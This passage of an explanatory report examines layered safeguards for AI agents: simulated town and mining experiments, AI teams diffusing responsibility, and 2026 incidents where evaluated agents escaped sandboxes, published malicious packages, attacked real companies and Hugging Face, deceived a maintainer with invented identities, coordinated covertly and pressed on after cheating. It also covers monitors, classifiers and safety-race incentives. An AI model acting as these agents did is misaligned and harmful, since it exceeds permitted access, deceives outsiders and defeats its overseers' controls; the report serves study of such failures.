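where p is the chance of being penalised, S is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. In the town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate, an intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, the expected penalty was about 69 points. With witness proof it was about 34. Crime therefore paid even for an agent that cared only about its points. If agents had reported two crimes in five, certain proof would have raised the expected penalty to 84 points, just enough to deter such an agent. It probably wouldn't have deterred Anchor, to judge by its reasoning.

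### What refusal prevents and what it leaves

In the 18 runs in which a rule blocked all four crime tools, the agents attempted 341 crimes and committed none. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues say, this follows from the design, because a refused action cannot take effect, whatever the agent's goals. Signing and recording every action without refusing any did not noticeably reduce crime.

The town was an easy case for refusal because its crime tools had no legitimate use, so the system could block those 4 of the 39 tools without checking whether a particular punch was justified. A firm can't simply block its agent's payment tool, because the agent uses it for both good and bad payments. Partial rules can also shift agents from one kind of harm to another. When the researchers allowed a small quota of each crime, the agents in one run used up the intimidation quota and moved on to punching.

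Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, investigated more systematically which behaviour depends on the agent and which on the system around it. In their simulated mining settlement, agents fetched water, dug ore and hauled loads. A ledger outside the agents checked each attempted act against the state of the settlement, then recorded it or rejected it with a reason. The original agents were conventional programs with stored beliefs. The researchers kept the ledger the same and changed the agents by disabling parts of them, shutting them down mid-task, replacing them with a language model, and feeding them false information. They usually ran each variation three times.

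How much work got done depended on the agents. When the researchers disabled the filter that decided which observations an agent stored, the average number of acts the ledger accepted in a week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. The agents also responded differently to refusals. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents tried about 40 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts.

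The ledger's guarantees held throughout. It never accepted an invalid act or the same piece of work twice, even after a restart. The language model kept no memory between sessions, so after a shutdown it had only the ledger's records to work from, but it could still resume its duties.

The test with false information shows most clearly what rules inside and outside the agent each contribute. The researchers told every agent about a batch of material that did not exist. Agents set to trust the source made roughly 900 attempts per run to use the material, and agents set to distrust the source made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, which kept the record correct, but only the agents' distrust prevented the wasted effort. Similarly, a payment tool could stop the invoice agent from paying an account that isn't on the list, but the agent would not clear the backlog if it spent the whole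 week trying to make that payment.

One objection is that the ledger's refusals are unsurprising because the researchers built it to refuse invalid acts. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to keep records consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do so under load. That is a fair answer for refusals, which the agents provoked thousands of times, but a weaker one for false claims of finished work. All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished work were true, so the check was never tested on a false one. More importantly, no agent had a reason to look for a way around the ledger. In Abdullah X's experiment, some agents found a way around a guard although nobody had asked them to look for one.

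### Who runs the rules, and on what evidence

In most of these experiments, an honest system applied the rules. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a dishonest one. The ten agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged complaints. While the host was honest, no agent committed a crime. The researchers then had it exempt its own agents, delete their crimes from the log and file false complaints against others. Over five runs, the host let through 71 crimes by its own side, all committed by Anchor. It upheld all 55 false complaints and none of the 42 genuine ones.

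In another condition, each organisation kept the record and checked other organisations' actions for itself. The same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The cheating followed a fixed script that the checks were designed to make ineffective, so these numbers show little more than that the system worked as intended. The agents' reaction is more informative. Those in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, though the town's rules allowed it. Outsiders who rely on somebody else's safeguards shouldn't assume that their own agents will notice when those safeguards are corrupt.

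The researchers have a stake in this result because two of the three designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their plans in advance and published their data, which reduces the risk of selective reporting. But they tested only one model, with three to five runs per condition, and the agents could not attack the protocol. It is an open question whether the protocol would withstand an attack, and the same question applies to any system that relies on signed records, including agent IDs.

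Even an honest system can go wrong if it lacks the right evidence. In another part of their project, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed the rules of a tribunal that decided who was to blame when part of the mine collapsed. One added rule made the record of a warning sign include the earlier safety reading that the warning had replaced. False accusations in sabotage cases fell from 44 to 4 out of 107. When the researchers later removed this information from at least half the records, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. The tribunal still issued as many verdicts as before, so someone monitoring only that number would have missed the change.

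More information did not always help the tribunal. When the researchers removed all the physical evidence, a tribunal that could still consult the agents' beliefs blamed an innocent agent in 60 of 102 cases. A tribunal without access to those beliefs did better by leaving every case unexplained. But after the researchers added a genuine eyewitness, access to beliefs let the tribunal name some culprits correctly. A check that makes judgments therefore needs the option of an "unknown" verdict, especially if it would otherwise block or punish somebody.

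### When nobody in the team is responsible

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. All the agents ran on the same model, so training could not explain a difference between the single agent and the team. The team's agents shared one goal, unlike the agents in *Worse Together*, which served different people.

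In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

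Teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and only 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. In the second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

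The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups when each person leaves a problem for somebody else. The programmers kept to the parts the manager had assigned them. A team was less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real patient data, and less likely to fix harm that it found. On average across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. After the researchers accounted for whether anybody had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

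This suggests a cause but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign those three behaviours at random and relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify them in the transcripts. For the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap.

Several natural remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, mutual review and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. It was most reliable to combine this lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, teams with both caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, and slightly more than a single agent. The document did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the programmers' individual decisions more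 cautious. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead made the work of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 more ethical.

A safety lead checks the work of other agents, as an external control would, but it is another copy of the same model following a prompt. If the model's training had failed completely, appointing a lead would achieve little. The arrangement helps a team of well-trained agents act as well as one of them would alone, so it depends on alignment. All five models tested were Claude models, and others may respond differently to an assigned role.

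### Why a written rule worked in one place and failed in another

Abdullah X's full written rule eliminated violations, while the written ban in the market had almost no effect. No experiment has tested why, and the models differed, but differences between the rules may explain the results. Abdullah X's rule forbade a single, recognisable action and named a permitted alternative worth nearly as much to the agent. The market ban forbade a pattern that emerged over many rounds from production decisions that each looked harmless, and obeying it reduced the profit the agent was told to maximise. If this explanation is right, telling the firm's agent to ask a clerk before paying an unfamiliar account should work better than telling it to treat suppliers fairly.

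The external measures also varied in how well they worked. They were reliable when the harmful action was easy to define and the agent could not alter the evidence, as with the crime tools and the ledger. They failed when the agent could edit the record that the guard checked, or when the organisation running the system lied. Sanctions worked on agents that pursued profit but had no visible effect on one that pursued conflict. Results varied so much within each approach that an overall ranking of instructions and enforcement would mean little.

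Marsden and colleagues propose a further experiment that would vary both the agents and the institution. The firm, for example, could run two versions of a model, one with thorough alignment training and one without, each with and without a hard boundary on payments. If only the version without thorough training exploited gaps in the boundary, good training would be compensating for the boundary's weaknesses. If both versions exploited the same gaps, the second layer would add less protection than the firm might assume.

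## What did the 2026 incidents show when a layer was missing?

In the simulated workplaces and towns, researchers chose which rule to remove. In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations after a layer of protection had failed or been switched off. The organisations that ran the agents have published much about which safeguards were working at the time, so the incidents can serve as rough natural experiments, though without a control group.

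The most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a practice system to learn how dangerous the model could be. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to retrieve a piece of secret text (the flag) from a practice machine. Testers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would end the exercise at once. The main remaining protections for the outside world are then the isolation of the test environment and the model's own training.

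### Agents that were online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

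All four incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have access. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and no live monitor caught the mistake. The classifiers were off, but the models in the first three incidents had their usual safety training.

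Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the practice system, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data, deleted an account and stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

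An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

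An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target machine down on schedule. While looking for it, the model attacked strangers' systems and got into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise and stopped. This was the only one of the four incidents in which the agent's own judgement ended the attack.

### Whether the training had failed too

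In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This was defensible, because the prompt had given the models false information and exercises of this kind instruct models to attack something. Practice systems are also deliberately realistic, so a realistic target does not prove that an agent has left the exercise.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that judgement and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

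The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% during the attack. The model could recognise the real internet, but rarely did so once it had a plan that was acceptable only in a simulation.

They also used resampling, or rerunning a model from a point in the recorded transcript, often after editing what it had seen. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet kept it from using that route, and even then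 it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake, but they do not show that the model was knowingly lying. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the question as a private note, and in 13% when they did not. Its internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it had not written down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

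Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise. A registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about 67% of reruns. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

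A clear limit in the original prompt might therefore have prevented that attack, but such limits can become less effective over a long task. Researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's transcript that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a great deal of the model's own activity would have followed an instruction given at the start and could have weakened its effect.

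Researchers reran the research model for up to ten actions from the moment it had decided to stop, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. Its original decision was therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it had seemed. If each further stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would have stopped within about 120 actions. But the model might have continued indefinitely if it tended to repeat the same reasoning each time. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

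A model's ability to act on a good disposition also depended on its surroundings. Researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty. When they reran it from the point where it lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had been inclined to give up but had no working way to do so. An operator can provide such an exit with little effort. The firm with the invoice agent could let the agent report that some invoices cannot be cleared by Friday, and treat that report as an acceptable result.

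### Recreating the attacks

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents because a handful of transcripts cannot show how common a behaviour is. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another was a set of ordinary programming and data tasks that required the agent to probe or break the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
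|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This was no improvement on Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. The newer models improved more consistently on the sandbox tasks.

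The rates are probably too high as estimates for a fixed environment, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. They are also hard to interpret, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that correctly identifies a simulation may behave better on the real internet, but it may also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did.

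Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it identified one decision that contributed. It had developed exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these exercises scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports the earlier evidence that varied alignment training carries over better, though this result also comes from simulations.

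Anthropic also tested the three main transcripts against safeguards it had left off. The cybersecurity classifiers on its released Fable and Opus 5 models would have blocked all three attacks. Claude Code's action classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic says this is because the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. One monitor that ran only after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

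### Agents that were online on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, but it had allowed internet access deliberately. In July it tested seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. A sandbox kept the agents separate from the rest of AISI's systems, and none of them tried to break out of it.

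In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. This is some evidence of a difference between the models, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

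In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to people directly, and one recipient who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

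The agents had been active since 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic, and the institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself.

AISI had judged open access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain their behavior, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

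### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, from an environment that OpenAI had tested and intended to be sealed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that their sandboxes could reach. They got onto the internet and left messages for each other, although most were supposed to work alone. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible.

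This incident was much larger than the others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents using the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its research systems.

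OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' messages, and The Next Web reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the service and removed exposed credentials, but those leading the response did not know about the message board or realise its importance. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs after a security alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

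The tasks gave the agents a reason to keep going. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they continued the attack because they had read online that the scorer also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so continuing could not have improved their scores.

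During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents were rewarded for searching for hidden files, inspecting system settings and testing the limits of their tools, and they did so increasingly often. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI concludes only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the attack. A simplified recreation by Anthropic makes the link more plausible. None of Anthropic's production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a model it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38% of runs.

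Some of the research model's agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join. Others intervened to stop a transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then treated another agent's "GO" message as permission and ran it. The few agents that refused or intervened could not protect Hugging Face while many others continued.

OpenAI had also left its production safeguards off. In later tests, ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The prompt acts on the models' disposition and some of the software restricts their actions, so the figure does not show which layer caused the reduction. OpenAI also reports that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging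 Face breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, and a warning might not have been enough, since staff received the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

Outside investigators examined only part of this account. OpenAI invited two organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more transcripts after they pointed out gaps. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI redacted parts of their report, and that their task did not include checking OpenAI's own report. The evidence about training and missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and advisers it engaged.

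### Agents that had no instructions to hack

A less dramatic case, from June, arose during a research task rather than a hacking exercise. An OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it also wrote files to a server, but investigators had not confirmed this as of September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had evidence that the model reached patients' records.

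Nobody noticed or stopped this agent at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

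In October Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on live websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes cases from both tests and the company's internal use. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that government websites were among those affected. A month earlier, Anthropic had called the behaviour in its four hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases do not refute this, because they are not known to have been as severe, but an agent will evidently work around a limit without being told to hack.

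### What ended each incident

| Incident | Safeguards off or broken | What the agents did | What ended or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Internet open by mistake, classifiers off | Published malicious software, entered a company's database | PyPI removed the package; the session later timed out |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | The same | Took and deleted a real company's data | The target stopped responding |
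| Anthropic, research model | The same | Broke into a stranger's system | The agent recognised a real company |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | The same, and no working way to give up | Broke into a stranger's system | The token budget ran out |
| AISI | Internet open and classifiers off on purpose, no purpose-built monitor | Tried to plant code and deceive people | A maintainer refused the code; AISI stopped the runs |
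| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Isolation breached, production safeguards and reasoning monitors off | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the runs after an alert |
| OpenAI, Medicare | The portal's limits did not hold | Reached non-public files | OpenAI's review, two months later |
| Anthropic, live websites | Live web access open, sites' restrictions did not hold | Submitted real forms, worked around restrictions | Anthropic's report; it then cut live access for internal evaluations |

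Three of Anthropic's runs ended for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as a time limit. PyPI and the open-source maintainer provided the missing layer without knowing about the tests, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the attacks.

The incidents cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use, because most involved reduced safeguards and very hard or impossible tasks. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But most of the 141,006 runs did not combine an open connection with a task the agent could not complete, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk when both conditions occur. It is an even poorer guide to the risk from a company's invoice agent, which has a different task and different safeguards.

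The incidents also cannot show which missing layer mattered most, because the models, tasks, safeguards and time limits all varied at once. Investigators found several cases only because another incident had prompted them to look. In an August security update, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search had missed an incident.

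### Isolation or good behaviour

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In the same assessment, it writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". These statements are compatible, because a developer can demand appropriate behavior from a model even if isolation alone would have prevented these incidents.

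The claim about isolation is convincing for Anthropic's own cases, because its agents used a connection that somebody had left open, but it would be a poor general rule. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents and had tested the sandbox, but the agents still got out. AISI had a reason to allow internet access, and the Medicare agent needed the web for its research. In such cases, safety must depend partly on how the agent behaves, or on a safeguard that can distinguish a download from an attack.

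Anthropic's demand on the model is also reasonable, but an operator could not have relied on the model to meet it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none had combined conflicting evidence about whether the situation was simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

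### What the organisations changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, before resuming them, added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments and extended monitoring to most of its internal agents.

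Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with fewer safeguards. They should keep tests offline by default, confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, and monitor agents live. In prompts, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. That instruction still applies if the environment turns out to have internet access.

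On the alignment side, Anthropic is removing more training tasks that reward cheating and adding impossible ones that reward stopping. Its pre-release tests now include the situations these incidents exposed. Some of the training work had begun in April, when the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken instructions. Mythos 5's later behaviour shows that this clean-up was not enough, though Anthropic suspects it prevented worse.

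AISI does not train the models it tests, so it is changing their environment. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that tasks are solvable as intended. Staff must now justify internet access each time. AISI is also studying the agents' behaviour with Anthropic and OpenAI, which can change how the agents are trained.

OpenAI changed both layers. It is building stronger sandboxes and adding barriers between them and the internet. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the decision of 27 June more directly than a better sandbox would. In training, OpenAI is rewarding models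 for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions over long tasks.

OpenAI acknowledged that these measures brought significant costs and delays to its research. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

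## Which safeguards are skipped under competitive pressure?

Most of the safeguards missing in the 2026 incidents already existed. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored its riskiest internal work, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without its exercises in accepting failure, partly because staff found the resulting model more usable. Chan's second argument for a backup was that competing companies would leave out protections they know how to provide. How likely this is depends on a protection's drawbacks, who bears them and who is harmed when it is missing.

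### What safety costs

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. This can be money or time, but often it is mainly performance. The higher the tax, the more tempting it is to skip the safety measure. Dung and Mai's extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but developers would give up so much that many would ignore the proposal.

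Alignment methods differ widely in how likely they are to be skipped under competitive pressure. Developers readily use training on human feedback because it also makes a model more helpful and keeps it from insulting customers. Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks each hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, has little commercial appeal. Neither does Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals, and that would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid both methods for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might take them up. Their forecast rests on theoretical analysis, though they also know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification.

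OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring, an environmental safeguard, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. If a company monitored half of its models' activity at this rate, monitoring would add 10% to the computing power it uses to run models, which is still a lot for a company short of computing power.

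### A race between two developers

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two developers compete for a market worth 100. If each pays 10 for a safeguard, or both skip it, they split the market equally. If only one skips it, that developer releases its product sooner and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. A developer that skips the safeguard has an expected loss, L, equal to the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost that developer. In this example, L is 15.

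| Result for one developer | Rival pays for the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the safeguard | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Skips it | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A developer ends up with 15 more by skipping the safeguard, whether or not its rival skips it. Both therefore skip it and get 35 each, although they would have had 40 each if neither had skipped. Neither can do better by changing course alone, because a developer that starts using the safeguard while its rival does not drops from 35 to 20.

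Paying is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

L > 20 + 10,

where 20 is the market share a developer gives up by paying, and 10 is the price of the safeguard. In this example, lost time matters more than money. If a government handed out the safeguard for nothing but it still slowed its users down, a developer with an L of 15 would go on skipping it. If the safeguard still cost 10 but no longer affected anybody's market share, both developers would pay.

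If L were below 10, both developers would be better off skipping the safeguard, so they would have no reason to seek an agreement. The people harmed by their agents might still want the safeguard, but the table includes harm to outsiders only if the developer has to pay for it.

The example leaves out a good deal. Real companies compete for years, so they can respond to each other's restraint or lack of it. Safeguards come in degrees, and nobody knows the value of L. One developer's accident can also bring suspicion or new laws on the others, and some owners and employees care about harm they would never have to pay for. The example also assumes that customers don't care about safety. Still, it distinguishes the price of a safeguard from the competitive disadvantage of using it, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

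### Who pays and who bears the loss

Developers pay for alignment, but much of the loss from poor alignment falls on others. If a firm's invoice agent pays for goods that never arrived, the firm loses the money, and the developer loses at most a customer. The developer therefore has a reason to train away faults that customers notice, but less reason to spend money on rare failures, because a customer choosing between two models can hardly tell which one will empty an account once in a million payments.

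Operators pay for sandboxes and access limits, and they often bear the loss themselves when they go without. This gives them a reason to be careful, yet many users of coding agents work with permission checks or other safeguards off. This can happen without competition between companies, because an interruption takes the user's time now, while an accident may never happen, and an employee with a deadline is under pressure even if the firm has no rivals.

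An operator has less to lose when its agent harms somebody else. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were operators in the 2026 incidents because they ran the agents and set up the test environments. The break-ins mostly affected organisations that had no say in how carefully those tests were isolated.

Banks and websites have different incentives from AI developers. A bank that refunds stolen money pays for both its fraud checks and the fraud they miss, so it bears much more of the full loss than a developer does. It has no reason to drop those checks just because a developer is in a hurry. Competition can still weaken safeguards, since a shop that turns away too many legitimate agents may lose sales to one that lets all agents in.

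Individual organisations have less reason to build shared infrastructure than any other safeguard. Suppose an agent ID system would cost $20 to build and save each of ten websites $3. The sites would save $30 together, but no single site would spend $20 to save $3. Economists call something a public good if its builder cannot keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Agent IDs are only partly a public good, because an issuer could charge for them. But a fee would discourage the first users, when the system most needs them. This may help explain why standards agencies and industry groups are doing much of the work on agent identity, and why that work is slow.

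### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have put in writing how their own precautions depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it included a commitment to pause development. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

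Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

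In its policy, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its firmest commitment is to maintain its existing protections, including classifiers and access controls, against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. For AI that could automate much of AI research, it plans to log and analyse all its critical development work and systematically test its models' alignment. It recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even state-backed thieves could not misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet this more demanding standard alone, so whether it does depends partly on its competitors.

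If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable AI, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match their level of safety, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. It has not promised to delay in a close race against careless rivals, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

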